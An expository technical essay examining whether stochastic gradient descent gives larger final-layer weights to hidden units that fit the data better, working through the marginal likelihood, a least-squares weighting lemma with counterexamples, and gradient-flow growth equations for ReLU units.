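# Does stochastic gradient descent give more weight to the hidden units that fit the data better?

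## The claim, and three ways to read it

In *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard family of procedures for training neural networks, to train a small network to recognise pictures of clothing. They then sorted the units of its last hidden layer into groups by the size of the weights on them. The groups with larger weights had predicted the labels better on their own over the course of training. They concluded that SGD gives more weight to the parts of a network that fit the data well, and perhaps to the parts that generalise well, meaning that they also predict examples outside the training data.

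That last clause is why the claim is interesting. The network has about 199,000 adjustable numbers and 60,000 training pictures, so many different settings would fit the training data, and some would do badly on new pictures. Trained networks nevertheless tend to generalise well. Researchers often explain this by an implicit bias, a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training method, not the loss. If SGD did give more weight to the hidden units that fit the data better, that could be one such bias.

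"SGD gives more weight to what fits" could describe a pattern in trained networks, a process that produces the pattern, or something specific to SGD. An experiment can settle one of these and leave the others open.

### The network and one step of training

A multilayer perceptron is a neural network built from layers of simple units, in which each unit takes in the outputs of the whole layer below. Lyle and colleagues trained one with layers of 200, 200 and 10 units on Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the network takes 784 numbers as input.

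Each unit in the first layer multiplies the 784 numbers by its own 784 weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Each unit in the second layer does the same with the first layer's 200 activations. These two layers are called hidden because their values are neither the input nor the answer, and their nodes are called hidden units. The second is the penultimate layer, the last one before the output.

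The ten output units each produce a score for one class. For a picture $x$ and a class $c$ the score is

$$z_c(x) = b_c + \sum_{j=1}^{200} w_{cj}\, h_j(x),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the activation of penultimate unit $j$, $b_c$ is a constant, and $w_{cj}$ is the final-layer weight from unit $j$ to class $c$. Each penultimate unit thus has ten final-layer weights, and it may matter a great deal to the score for "sandal" and hardly at all to the score for "coat". A weight can be negative, in which case a high activation counts against the class. "Large" therefore means large in absolute value.

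The softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all ten exponentials. The cross-entropy loss on a picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11. A network that spreads the probability evenly over the ten classes has a loss of about 2.30 on every picture, which is a useful baseline for a network that has learned nothing.

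Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss in many small steps. For one step of SGD, the program draws a minibatch, a small random sample of training pictures, and computes the average loss on it, $\ell_{\mathcal{B}}$. It then computes the gradient of that average, which gives for each adjustable number the rate at which the loss would change if that number changed. Finally it moves every number a little way against its gradient:

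$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla \ell_{\mathcal{B}}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and constants, and $\eta$, the step size, is a small positive number. With minibatches of 100 pictures, 600 steps make one pass through the training set. Full-batch gradient descent is the same except that it uses all 60,000 pictures for every step, which removes the randomness of the sampling.

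Two features of this procedure matter for the claim. First, SGD updates all the layers at once, so the 2,000 final-layer weights change while the activations they multiply are also changing. Second, each update depends only on the loss of the whole network. The algorithm never compares sets of hidden units or measures how well any set would do alone, so if SGD gives more weight to the parts of the network that fit the data well, it must do so as a by-product of reducing the network's loss.

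### Groups, standalone fit and summed training loss

A group, which Lyle and colleagues call a submodel or subnetwork, is a set of hidden units scored together as one small predictor. They formed their groups after training, separately for each class. The ten penultimate units with the largest weights for that class made the first group, the next ten made the second, and so on, dividing 200 units into twenty groups. The definition also allows groups to be formed without using the weights.

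Standalone fit is how well a unit or group predicts the labels without the other penultimate units or the network's own output layer. The group keeps everything beneath it, including all 200 units of the first hidden layer, because it would have no activations otherwise. To turn the group's ten activations into a prediction, Lyle and colleagues trained a simple logistic classifier. Such a classifier is called a probe, and it measures what information about the labels the activations contain, whether or not the network uses it.

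How well a group of units fits the data alone can differ a good deal from what it contributes to the network. If two groups carry exactly the same information, they fit equally well alone, but the network would lose little if one were removed and the other took over its share. A group that predicts poorly alone may correct the other units' mistakes. The SGD update depends on the whole network's errors, so it does not necessarily depend on how well each group fits alone.

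Fit also changes during training, and there are several ways to boil a whole history down to one number. The summed training loss (SOTL, for "sum over training losses", in the sources) adds up the loss over the course of training:

$$\text{SOTL} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t.$$

For a whole network, $\ell_t$ is the loss on the minibatch at step $t$, which SGD computes anyway. For a group, the experimenter has to measure standalone fit at several points during training and add up the probe's losses. A low sum means the group became a good predictor early.

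In an invented example with four measurements, group A has losses of 1.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and group B has 2.1, 1.4, 0.7 and 0.3. Group B predicts better at the end, but A has the lower sum, 2.8 against 4.5. The sum also differs from the time taken to reach a fixed loss. Group A gets below 1.0 sooner, but only B gets below 0.4. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), Lyle's doctoral thesis, notes that for learning curves in general, no single threshold reproduces the ranking by area under the curve, which in effect averages over many thresholds.

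The final loss is simpler than the sum, but there are two reasons to use the sum. First, a similar sum in Bayesian statistics is related to the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data averaged over its prior on parameters. Second, a blog post on the work, also titled *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, argues that a network's final-layer weights and activations train together, so a weight should reflect how predictive its unit has been during training more than how predictive it is at the end. This second reason is a conjecture, but an experiment can check it by computing both the sum and the final loss.

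### Association, causation and attribution

The weakest reading is that large final-layer weights are associated with groups that fit well alone. This describes trained networks, not how training produced them. A plot of weight against summed training loss would support this reading if it sloped downward for most classes and for networks trained from different random starting weights. A flat or rising slope would count against it, as would a slope that depended on arbitrary choices, such as putting twelve units in a group instead of ten.

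The experiment directly measures an association, but the paper's wording goes further. Lyle and colleagues predicted that gradient descent would favour units with low summed loss and that these would "therefore" end up with larger weights, and they report that "SGD assigns larger weights to subnetworks that perform well". A referee for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, raised a related concern in the reviews on NeurIPS's page for *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020). The referee asked how far the neural-network results supported a story about model selection, and whether it would be safer to read them only as a relationship between summed training loss and generalisation. The blog post is fairly modest about this, describing the results as "far from the final word on the topic".

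On the causal reading, a group's weight grew because the group fit well. If the same units had fit worse, with everything else unchanged, their weights would have ended up smaller. Fit and weight could be associated without this being true. Large weights might instead cause the good fit. In backpropagation, the method that computes the gradient, the signal from the output reaches a penultimate unit through that unit's final-layer weights, so a unit that starts with large weights may get larger updates to its incoming weights and learn the labels sooner. Or a third factor may cause both, such as random incoming weights that happen to make a unit active on useful pictures from the start.

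If, among units with equal weights early in training, standalone fit predicts how much each weight grows afterwards, that is some evidence for the causal reading. If starting weights predict final weights and fit adds nothing to the prediction, that is some evidence against it. An intervention would be stronger evidence. An experimenter could pick ten penultimate units before training, spoil their information about the labels while keeping the typical size of their activations the same, and see whether their final-layer weights end up smaller than in an untouched copy of the network. The experimenter has to choose the units in advance because groups sorted by final weight do not exist until training is over. To test the reverse influence, an experimenter could freeze the final layer at random values and train only the layers below. If the units with larger frozen weights still become better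 predictors, weight can produce fit. The association alone would then be poor evidence for the causal reading, though that reading could still be true, since both influences may operate at once.

Attribution is the claim that the effect is due to SGD, and that another method minimising the same loss would not produce it. This is separate from causation. Good fit might cause large weights under any competent training method, because a low loss requires large weights on good predictors. The effect would then be due to the loss rather than to SGD. The theoretical argument in Lyle and colleagues is of this kind, since it concerns the best possible weights in a linear regression, which are the same whichever method finds them. Conversely, SGD might produce the association by making units with large weights fit better, even if good fit has no effect on the weights.

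A much simpler problem gives a clean example of an effect that can be attributed to SGD. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains linear networks to reproduce their input from noisy examples. In the one-dimensional version, the network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and the expected loss is lowest anywhere on the curve $ab = 1$. Gradient flow, an idealised descent in infinitely small steps on the expected loss, would stop wherever it first met the curve. SGD keeps drifting along the curve and settles at $a = b = 1$ or $a = b = -1$, where the average squared size of the single-example gradient, which is $4(a^2 + 1/a^2)$ on the curve, is smallest. The expected loss is the same all along the curve, so it can't explain why SGD settles at those points, but SGD's finite, noisy steps can. The example doesn't support the 2020 claim, because it isn't about which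 hidden units get weight, but it does show the form that an attribution to SGD has to take.

Something similar could be true of final-layer weights. Doubling all the incoming weights and the constant of a ReLU unit in the penultimate layer doubles its activation. Halving its ten final-layer weights then leaves every class score unchanged. Both versions of the network have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine the size of a final-layer weight, which could depend on the training method or the random start.

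Testing attribution means comparing SGD with another method, and the answer depends on which one. Full-batch gradient descent from the same starting weights isolates the effect of random minibatches. A solver that computes the best final layer directly from the finished activations removes that layer's training history. In each case the networks should reach about the same training loss, since otherwise a difference in the weights may only mean that one method got further than the other. If the link between weight and fit is much weaker under the alternative, that counts for attribution, and if it is equally strong, that counts against. The results could well be mixed. If full-batch descent gives the same link as SGD while the solver gives none, the link depends on the final layer learning by gradient steps alongside the layers below it, and not on the random minibatches.

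## Why linear regression gives the most weight to the best single predictor

The expectation that well-fitting hidden units would end up with large weights came from a simpler problem. In that problem, several models each predict the same list of numbers, and a linear regression multiplies each model's predictions by a weight and adds the results. Lyle and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the regression with the lowest squared error gives the largest weight to the model that predicts best alone. They also showed that a model's error in this result can cover its whole history of learning, which connects the result to the marginal likelihood.

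### The marginal likelihood as a sum of losses

A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a probability distribution over its possible parameter settings $\theta$, and turns it into a posterior as it takes in data. The marginal likelihood of a model $\mathcal{M}$ is the probability it gives to the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, averaged over the prior:

$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid\mathcal{M}) = \int P(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta\mid\mathcal{M})\,d\theta.$$

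A model that could produce many different datasets has to spread its probability thinly over them. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) compares a straight line through the origin with a polynomial of 100 terms, with the same normal prior on every coefficient. If the data lie on such a line, both models can fit them exactly. The straight-line model still has a much higher marginal likelihood, because very few polynomials drawn from the polynomial model's prior look like straight lines.

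The same quantity can also be computed one data point at a time. If $\mathcal{D}_{<i}$ stands for all the points before the $i$-th, then

$$\log P(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(\mathcal{D}_i \mid \mathcal{D}_{<i}).$$

Each term in the log marginal likelihood is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the next point after learning from the earlier ones. The negative of each term is a loss, so the negative log marginal likelihood is the sum of the losses over the course of learning.

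For example, suppose a coin lands heads four times in a row. Model F treats the coin as fair and gives each head a probability of 1/2. Model U starts with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely and is updated after each flip, so it gives the four heads probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. U's losses are 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22, which add up to 1.61. F's loss is 0.69 each time, or 2.77 in total. The marginal likelihoods are therefore 1/5 for U and 1/16 for F.

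Lyle and colleagues show the same effect on images of handwritten digits, using two Bayesian models that correspond to infinitely wide neural networks. The log marginal likelihood of the fully connected model fell steadily with each new image. For the convolutional model, whose structure suits images, the falls were smaller from the start and shrank as it took in more data, so it finished with the higher log marginal likelihood.

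Models that train faster do not always have a higher marginal likelihood, although the 2020 paper summarises the result that way. Lotfi and colleagues object that this summary is "not generally true". *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a model that takes more steps to converge can still have the higher marginal likelihood if its first term is high enough. Suppose one model has losses of 6.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first model has learned nearly everything after a single point, but its total loss is 6.3, against 2.8 for the second, so its marginal likelihood is lower.

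This dispute is partly about what "faster" means. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* defines it as a smaller area under the loss curve, which makes the claim true by definition. But Lotfi and colleagues also object, more substantively, that the early terms count as much as the late ones, even though the early ones may have little to do with how well the trained model predicts new data. They propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first terms of the sum.

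This sum also differs from the summed training loss of a network. *Hyperparameter Optimization through Neural Network Partitioning* (Mlodozeniec, Reisser and Louizos, 2023) describes the Bayesian sum as a type of cross-validation in a fixed order, since each point tests a model trained only on the points before it. In ordinary network training, this holds at most for the first pass through the data, because after that the parameters have already been adjusted to every training example. The training loss summed over many passes therefore resembles the marginal likelihood but is not an estimate of it.

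### The lower bound

The log of an average probability is often hard to compute. It is easier to draw parameters from the posterior and average the logs instead, which gives the quantity that Lyle and colleagues call $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D})$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_{<i})}\big[\log P(\mathcal{D}_i\mid\theta)\big].$$

An average of logs is never larger than the log of the average, so $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D})$ is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The gap between them is

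$$\log P(\mathcal{D}) - \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_{<i})\,\big\|\,P(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_{\le i})\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are the same. Each KL term here measures how far one data point moves the posterior. $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D})$ therefore penalises a model for these shifts as well as for the prediction errors that the marginal likelihood already includes.

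The penalty can change which model ranks higher. After two heads, the marginal likelihood is 1/3 for model U and 1/4 for the fair coin, F, so U ranks higher. But $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D})$ is $-1.50$ for U and $-1.39$ for F, so the bound ranks F higher. F has no gap because it has no parameters to update. After four heads, both measures rank U higher, with $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D})$ at $-2.08$ for U and $-2.77$ for F. The theorem about regression weights concerns $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D})$, so it supports a claim about the marginal likelihood only where both measures rank the models in the same order.

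Lyle and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which averages the probabilities from $k$ posterior samples before taking the log. This bound gets tighter as $k$ grows. A referee for their paper pointed out that the difference between the two bounds varies from model to model, and so might change the ordering of the models.

In a regression with normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the log probability of a target is a constant minus the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$. So ranking models by $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D})$ is the same as ranking them by total expected squared error, where each model predicts each point before learning from it.

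For linear models, gradient descent can estimate this sum. The procedure draws starting parameters from the prior and adds noise to the targets. It then trains on the first $i-1$ points until convergence, with a penalty on moving away from the starting parameters, and records the squared error on point $i$. It then adds point $i$ to the training set and repeats. Lyle and colleagues rely on an earlier result that this kind of training gives exact samples from the posterior of a linear model. With a finite step size and a finite number of steps, the samples are only approximate.

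### The best weights for fixed predictors

The theorem rests on a fact about ordinary least squares, which Lyle and colleagues state as Lemma A.1. Let $y$ be the list of targets for the $n$ training points, and let $f_i$ be the list of predictions from predictor $i$. Write $\|v\|^2$ for the sum of the squares of the entries in a list $v$. Suppose that every predictor equals the target plus an error,

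$$f_i = y + e_i,$$

and that the errors are orthogonal to the target and to one another. Two lists are orthogonal if multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. Orthogonal errors neither reinforce nor cancel one another overall.

The combined prediction is $\sum_i w_i f_i$. Orthogonality removes all the cross terms from its squared error, which leaves

$$\Big\|\sum_i w_i f_i - y\Big\|^2 = \|y\|^2\Big(1-\sum_i w_i\Big)^2 + \sum_i w_i^2\,\|e_i\|^2.$$

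The first part is the cost of reproducing the target at the wrong size, and the second is the error that the predictors bring with them. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, so for every $i$

$$w_i\,\|e_i\|^2 = \|y\|^2\Big(1-\sum_j w_j\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the same for all the predictors. Each weight must therefore be proportional to $1/\|e_i\|^2$, and the predictor with the smallest error gets the most weight. Solving for the sum of the weights gives the exact values:

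$$w_i = \frac{\|y\|^2/\|e_i\|^2}{1+\sum_j \|y\|^2/\|e_j\|^2}.$$

In a small example, three training points have targets $(10, 0, 0)$, so $\|y\|^2 = 100$. Predictor A gives $(10, 5, 0)$ and predictor B gives $(10, 0, 10)$, so their squared errors are 25 and 100. The ratios $\|y\|^2/\|e_i\|^2$ are 4 and 1, which makes the weights $4/6 = 0.667$ for A and $1/6 = 0.167$ for B. A gets four times B's weight because its squared error is a quarter of B's.

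Linear regression gives B some weight even though A is better, because the error B adds grows with the square of its weight, so a small weight adds little error. With the best weights, the combination has a squared error of 16.7, compared with 25 for A alone, or 20 for A multiplied by 0.8, its best weight when used alone.

The proof printed in 2020 has $w_i$ in the last term of the loss where it should have $w_i^2$, which the thesis corrects. Without the square, the loss would have no minimum, because moving weight from the worse predictor to the better one would lower it without limit. The printed formula for the weights also fixes their sum in advance. In this example it would give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, with a squared error of 20 instead of 16.7. Neither error affects the ranking.

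A referee for Lyle and colleagues' paper asked why, given this result, one would not directly choose the model with the lowest error. The question is fair if the only goal is to select a model. The result matters for neural networks because the regression ranks the predictors without comparing them one by one, and a network's output layer, like the regression, is a weighted sum.

### Where the ranking fails

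The lemma requires the predictors to be on the same scale. If every entry of predictor A is multiplied by 10, giving $(100, 50, 0)$, the best weight for it falls tenfold to 0.067. The combined prediction and the information in A don't change, but A now has less weight than the poorer predictor B. Dividing B by 10 instead raises its weight to 1.67, well above A's 0.667. Multiplying all the predictors by the same positive factor doesn't change the order of their weights.

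Scale is a serious concern for hidden units because nothing in the loss fixes the size of a ReLU unit's activation. A probe with no penalty on large weights doesn't reveal the problem, because it can rescale the activations, so a unit is equally informative to it at any size. An experimenter could then see a weak or reversed link between weight and standalone fit only because the better units happened to have larger activations.

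Even when the predictors have equal scales, linear regression can give the best single predictor no weight if the errors of the others cancel. Suppose predictor A still gives $(10, 5, 0)$ and B still gives $(10, 0, 10)$, and we add a predictor C that gives $(10, 0, -10)$. B and C each have a squared error of 100, compared with 25 for A. But the average of B and C is $(10, 0, 0)$, which is the target, so the best weights are 0.5 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for A.

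More generally, when linear regression combines a good predictor $y+u$ with the pair $y+e$ and $y-e$, it gives the pair all the weight, however large $e$ is. The thesis gives this as the reason for its assumption about errors, since a model may get extra weight for cancelling other models' errors even though it fits the data less well. The penultimate units of a network are trained together to reduce the same loss, so some of them probably cancel one another's errors.

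A better predictor can also get a smaller weight if it has duplicates. Suppose that the regression has five identical copies of A and one of B. The copies affect the prediction only through their total weight, and the best total is still 0.667. If they share it equally, each copy gets 0.133, which is less than B's 0.167, even though each copy predicts better than B. Sorting the units into groups wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since the copies could fall into different groups.

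The regression is working correctly in all three cases. It sets the weights to make the combined prediction accurate, and these weights rank the predictors by their individual accuracy only under the lemma's assumptions.

### From fixed predictors to models that learn

In Proposition 3.5, Lyle and colleagues apply the lemma to Bayesian linear regression models that learn from the data in order. For each point $i$, every model computes its posterior from the earlier points and draws one prediction for point $i$ from that posterior. Each model therefore has a list of $n$ predictions, the first made before any training and the last made after training on all but the last point. A linear regression then finds one weight for each model's list.

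The proposition assumes that all the models have the same known noise variance. It also carries over the two conditions of the lemma, though they now need to hold only on average over the random draws. The lists must have equal inner products with the targets, which puts them on the same scale, and the parts of the lists that are orthogonal to the targets must be orthogonal to one another. Under these conditions, the list from model $i$ is $\alpha y + e_i + \zeta_i$, where $\alpha$ is a positive factor that all the models share, $e_i$ is the error of the model's average prediction, and $\zeta_i$ is the random part of the draw. The expected squared error of the combination is

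$$\|y\|^2\Big(1-\alpha\sum_i w_i\Big)^2 + \sum_i w_i^2\Big(\|e_i\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|\zeta_i\|^2\Big).$$

This has the same form as before, so each weight is inversely proportional to $\|e_i\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|\zeta_i\|^2$. The expected squared error of model $i$ alone is that quantity plus a term that is the same for every model, $(1-\alpha)^2\|y\|^2$. Since $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D})$ is a constant minus $1/(2\sigma^2)$ times the expected squared error, the model with the highest $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D})$ has the lowest expected squared error and therefore gets the most weight.

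A model that learns slowly has many poor predictions in its list, and these lower its weight even if it ends up as the best predictor. This led to the idea that a final-layer weight might reflect how predictive a unit was throughout training. The analogy is imperfect because the regression is fitted to predictions from every stage of learning at once, whereas a network's output layer receives only the current activations at each step, and later steps can undo the effect of earlier ones. The weights of units that are still learning need a separate analysis.

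### Three tests on linear models

Lyle and colleagues tested the proposition on three model-selection problems in which its assumptions hold only roughly. In the one they describe most fully, each of the 30 data points has a random target between 0 and 1. Each point also has 15 informative features, each equal to the target plus normal noise, and 15 features of pure noise. The candidate models use the first $d$ features, with $d$ running from 5 to 30, and the best choice is $d = 15$.

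The second problem is a synthetic linear regression, and the candidates differ in the variance of their prior, which sets the strength of regularisation. The third uses handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Its models take as inputs random wave-like functions of the pixels, known as random Fourier features, and differ in the frequency of the waves.

Lyle and colleagues first checked the bounds against the true marginal likelihood. Both ranked the same model highest in all three problems. In the feature problem, they also confirmed that the gap between the tighter bound and the true value shrinks as the number of samples grows. Samples from gradient descent left a slightly larger gap than exact posterior samples did.

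They then fitted the linear regression to three kinds of prediction:

- With concurrent sampling, the prediction for each point comes from a model that has learned only from the earlier points, as in the proposition.
- With posterior sampling, it comes from a model that has learned from the whole dataset, including the point in question.
- With prior sampling, it comes from a model that has learned nothing.

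In all three problems, the concurrent weights identified the same best model as the marginal likelihood and its lower bound. The posterior and prior weights did not rank the models consistently with the marginal likelihood, and in the prior-variance problem they showed opposite trends. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, these two baselines fail because regression on fully trained models identifies the one that best fits the training set, while regression on untrained models tends to give more weight to those with small predictions.

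The baselines show that regression on a model's outputs does not automatically recover the Bayesian ranking, and that it matters when during learning the model made its predictions.

The evidence is fairly narrow. The rankings are averages over five runs, and the reported agreement is only about which model comes first, which is weaker than agreement on the whole order. It is also unclear why the result held in the feature problem. Models with 15 and 16 features share nearly all of them, so the errors of their average predictions are probably far from orthogonal. The independent random draws may offset this by adding noise that the models do not share. If so, the result may not carry over to hidden units, whose activations contain no such noise.

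### What the result implies about SGD

The proposition describes only the minimum of a squared loss, not the method used to reach it. When every predictor in the lemma has some error, this minimum is unique. Solving the equations directly reaches it, as does full-batch gradient descent with a small enough step size, or SGD with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. All three methods give A a weight of 0.667 and B a weight of 0.167, so the result alone cannot support the attribution reading.

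Lyle and colleagues say that the ranking from gradient descent holds in the "infinite-sample, infinite-training-time limit". Before that limit, the result depends on the path that training takes. Suppose full-batch gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and uses a step size of 0.001. After one step, A and B each have a weight of 0.2, because both lists have the same inner product with the target. After four steps, the weights are 0.42 and 0.31. From then on, B's weight falls while A's continues to rise. Stopping at four steps would give the right order but far too small a difference, and another method could reach different weights after the same amount of work.

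The method also matters when the loss has more than one minimum. Suppose there are two identical copies of A alongside B. Gradient descent always changes the weights of the two copies by the same amount, so any initial difference between them remains. If one copy starts at 0.5 and the other at 0, they finish at 0.583 and 0.083. The second copy is a better predictor than B but has only half of B's weight of 0.167. A solver that picks the smallest weights among the equally good solutions would instead give each copy 0.333.

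## How training changes the weight of a hidden unit

In the regression, the predictors were fixed and only their weights changed, but in a network, gradient descent changes a hidden unit's activations and the weight on it together, and each change affects the other. The simplest network where this happens has a single hidden layer, and its training equations are short enough to derive in full.

### The growth equations

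Take a network with one output, no constants, and ReLU hidden units:

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),\qquad \sigma(u)=\max(u,0).$$

Here $w_j$ is the list of unit $j$'s incoming weights, and $a_j$ is its outgoing weight, which corresponds to a final-layer weight. For $n$ training examples $(x_i,y_i)$, the residual $r_i=y_i-f(x_i)$ is the whole network's error on example $i$. The loss is $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i r_i^2$.

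Gradient flow changes each parameter at a rate equal to minus the derivative of the loss. For the outgoing weight this gives

$$\frac{da_j}{dt}=\frac1n\sum_i r_i\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x_i).$$

The right-hand side is the average product of the residual and the unit's activation. It is positive if the unit is mostly active on examples where the network's output is too low, and negative if the unit is mostly active where the output is too high.

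For the incoming weights, the chain rule adds a factor of $a_j$, and only the examples on which the unit is active contribute:

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=a_j\,g_j,\qquad g_j=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,w_j\cdot x_i>0} r_i\,x_i.$$

With this notation, the first equation becomes $da_j/dt=w_j\cdot g_j$. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) starts from the same pair of equations.

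As Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, point out, the units of such a network interact only through the residual.

The 2020 network had ten outputs and a cross-entropy loss, but its final-layer weights follow the same rule under gradient flow. Its residual for a class is 1 minus the predicted probability if the class is correct, and the negative of the predicted probability if it isn't.

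### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

By the first equation, $a_j^2$ changes at the rate $2a_j\,w_j\cdot g_j$. By the second, $\|w_j\|^2$ changes at exactly the same rate. Their difference therefore stays constant:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(a_j^2-\|w_j\|^2\right)=0.$$

*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks of any depth and any differentiable loss. If a unit has several outgoing weights, the sum of their squares replaces $a_j^2$. A unit in the last hidden layer can therefore gain large outgoing weights overall only if its incoming weights grow too.

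Under gradient flow, a ReLU unit's starting weights determine how its strength divides between its incoming and outgoing weights. The loss alone doesn't fix this split.

Much of the theory assumes that units start balanced, meaning that $a_j^2=\|w_j\|^2$. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Vidal and Mallada, 2023) assumes this in its proofs but uses an ordinary unbalanced start in its experiments. Du and colleagues say that common starting schemes give only small differences between layers. That is doubtful for a penultimate layer shaped like the one in the 2020 experiment. If every weight starts with variance 1/200, a common choice for layers with 200 inputs, the squares of a unit's 200 incoming weights add up to about 1, while the squares of its ten outgoing weights add up to about 0.05.

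SGD takes finite steps, so it conserves the difference only approximately. In the one-output network, a step of size $\eta$ changes it by

$$\eta^2\left[(w_j\cdot g_j)^2-a_j^2\|g_j\|^2\right],$$

with $g_j$ computed on the minibatch. For a balanced unit this is never positive, so the step either leaves the balance alone or tips it towards the incoming weights. The change is small for a small step size, but it can add up over many steps. For matrix factorisation, a simpler problem with two layers of weights, Du and colleagues prove that the two layers stay nearly balanced if the step size shrinks fast enough.

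### How small leads grow

Define the size of a unit as $s_j=|a_j|\,\|w_j\|$. For a balanced unit this equals $a_j^2$, and the growth equations reduce to

$$\frac{ds_j}{dt}=2\,s_j\,c_j,\qquad c_j=\operatorname{sign}(a_j)\,\frac1n\sum_i r_i\,\sigma(\hat w_j\cdot x_i),$$

where $\hat w_j$ is the incoming weight vector scaled to length 1. The number $c_j$ is the unit's signed alignment with the residual. If it is positive, making the unit larger would reduce the loss.

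A unit's size therefore grows like compound interest, at rate $2c_j$. Suppose two balanced units both start at size 0.01, with alignments of 0.5 and 0.4. Early in training the network's output is small, so the residual stays near its starting value and we can treat the alignments as constant. The first unit then grows as $0.01\,e^{t}$ and the second as $0.01\,e^{0.8t}$. When the first reaches 0.1, the second is at 0.063. The outgoing weights are the square roots of the sizes, so they are 0.32 and 0.25.

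The table shows how the result depends on the starting sizes.

| First unit: start, alignment | Second unit: start, alignment | Size of the second when the first reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.5 | 0.01, 0.4 | 0.063 |
| 0.0001, 0.5 | 0.0001, 0.4 | 0.025 |
| 0.01, 0.5 | 0.016, 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 0.02, 0.5 | 0.01, 0.5 | 0.05 |

When the units start smaller, the better-aligned one has more time to outgrow the other, and it ends this phase four times as large. In the third row, the second unit starts about 60% larger than the first, which is enough to cancel the first unit's better alignment.

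The units in the last row are identical except for their starting sizes. They point in the same direction, so their alignment is always equal and the ratio of their sizes stays at 2 to 1 throughout training. If the total size needed in that direction is 0.9, they finish at 0.6 and 0.3. They would be equally predictive under a probe, and their weights differ only because one happened to start larger. The gap between them widens as they grow, whereas in the regression, where only the outgoing weights changed, the gap between two copies of a predictor stayed constant.

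Solving the growth equation gives the size at the end of training:

$$\ln s_j(T)=\ln s_j(0)+2\int_0^T c_j(t)\,dt.$$

One conjecture in the blog post about the 2020 work is that a unit's final-layer weight reflects how predictive the unit has been throughout training. For a balanced unit under gradient flow, the weight does depend on the whole course of training, much as the summed training loss does. But it depends on the unit's alignment with the residual over that time, rather than on how predictive the unit was, and also on the starting size.

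### Alignment with the residual and standalone fit

If the network's output starts near zero, the residual nearly equals the target. A unit's alignment then depends on how well its own activations match the target, which is close to standalone fit. So the equations give some support to the 2020 claim, at least for early training from small weights.

Even then, the two measures can disagree. Suppose four examples have targets $(1,1,0,0)$. Unit A has activations $(1,1,0,0)$ and unit B has $(3,1,1,1)$, both with incoming weights of length 1. A predicts the targets perfectly, while B has a squared error of 0.67 even with its best multiplier. But the alignments are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so B grows faster. The measures can disagree because scaling a unit's activations scales its alignment but doesn't change its standalone fit, which is measured with a free multiplier.

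The measures can differ much more once the network has learned something. Suppose the targets are $(2,2,2,1)$. Units P and P′ both have activations $(1,1,1,0)$, but P′ starts at a hundredth of P's size. Unit Q has activations $(0,0,0,1)$. At first, P and P′ each have an alignment of 1.5, and Q has an alignment of 0.25. When the sizes of P and P′ add up to 2, the residual is approximately $(0,0,0,1)$. P and P′ then stop growing, while Q keeps growing until it reaches a size of 1.

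P′ finishes with a weight of about 0.02, and Q's weight is fifty times as large. Yet P′ alone predicts much better than Q alone, with a squared error of 1 at its best multiplier, compared with 12 for Q. Q gets more weight because it corrects an error that the other units leave.

An experimenter could therefore record each unit's alignment with the residual and how well the unit fits the data on its own. If alignment predicts how much the weights grow, and standalone fit doesn't improve the prediction, then good fit alone doesn't make a weight grow.

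### When a large weight produces a good fit

The incoming weights change in proportion to the outgoing weight, so a unit's outgoing weight also affects how well the unit fits the data. To isolate this effect, suppose we freeze the outgoing weights and hold $g_j$ constant at $(0,1)$. Two units start with the same activations and the same incoming weights, $(1,0)$, but their outgoing weights are 0.2 and 0.05. After 5 units of time, the first has incoming weights $(1,1)$ and the second has $(1,0.25)$. Their alignments with the residual are now 0.71 and 0.24. The first unit became more useful because its outgoing weight was larger.

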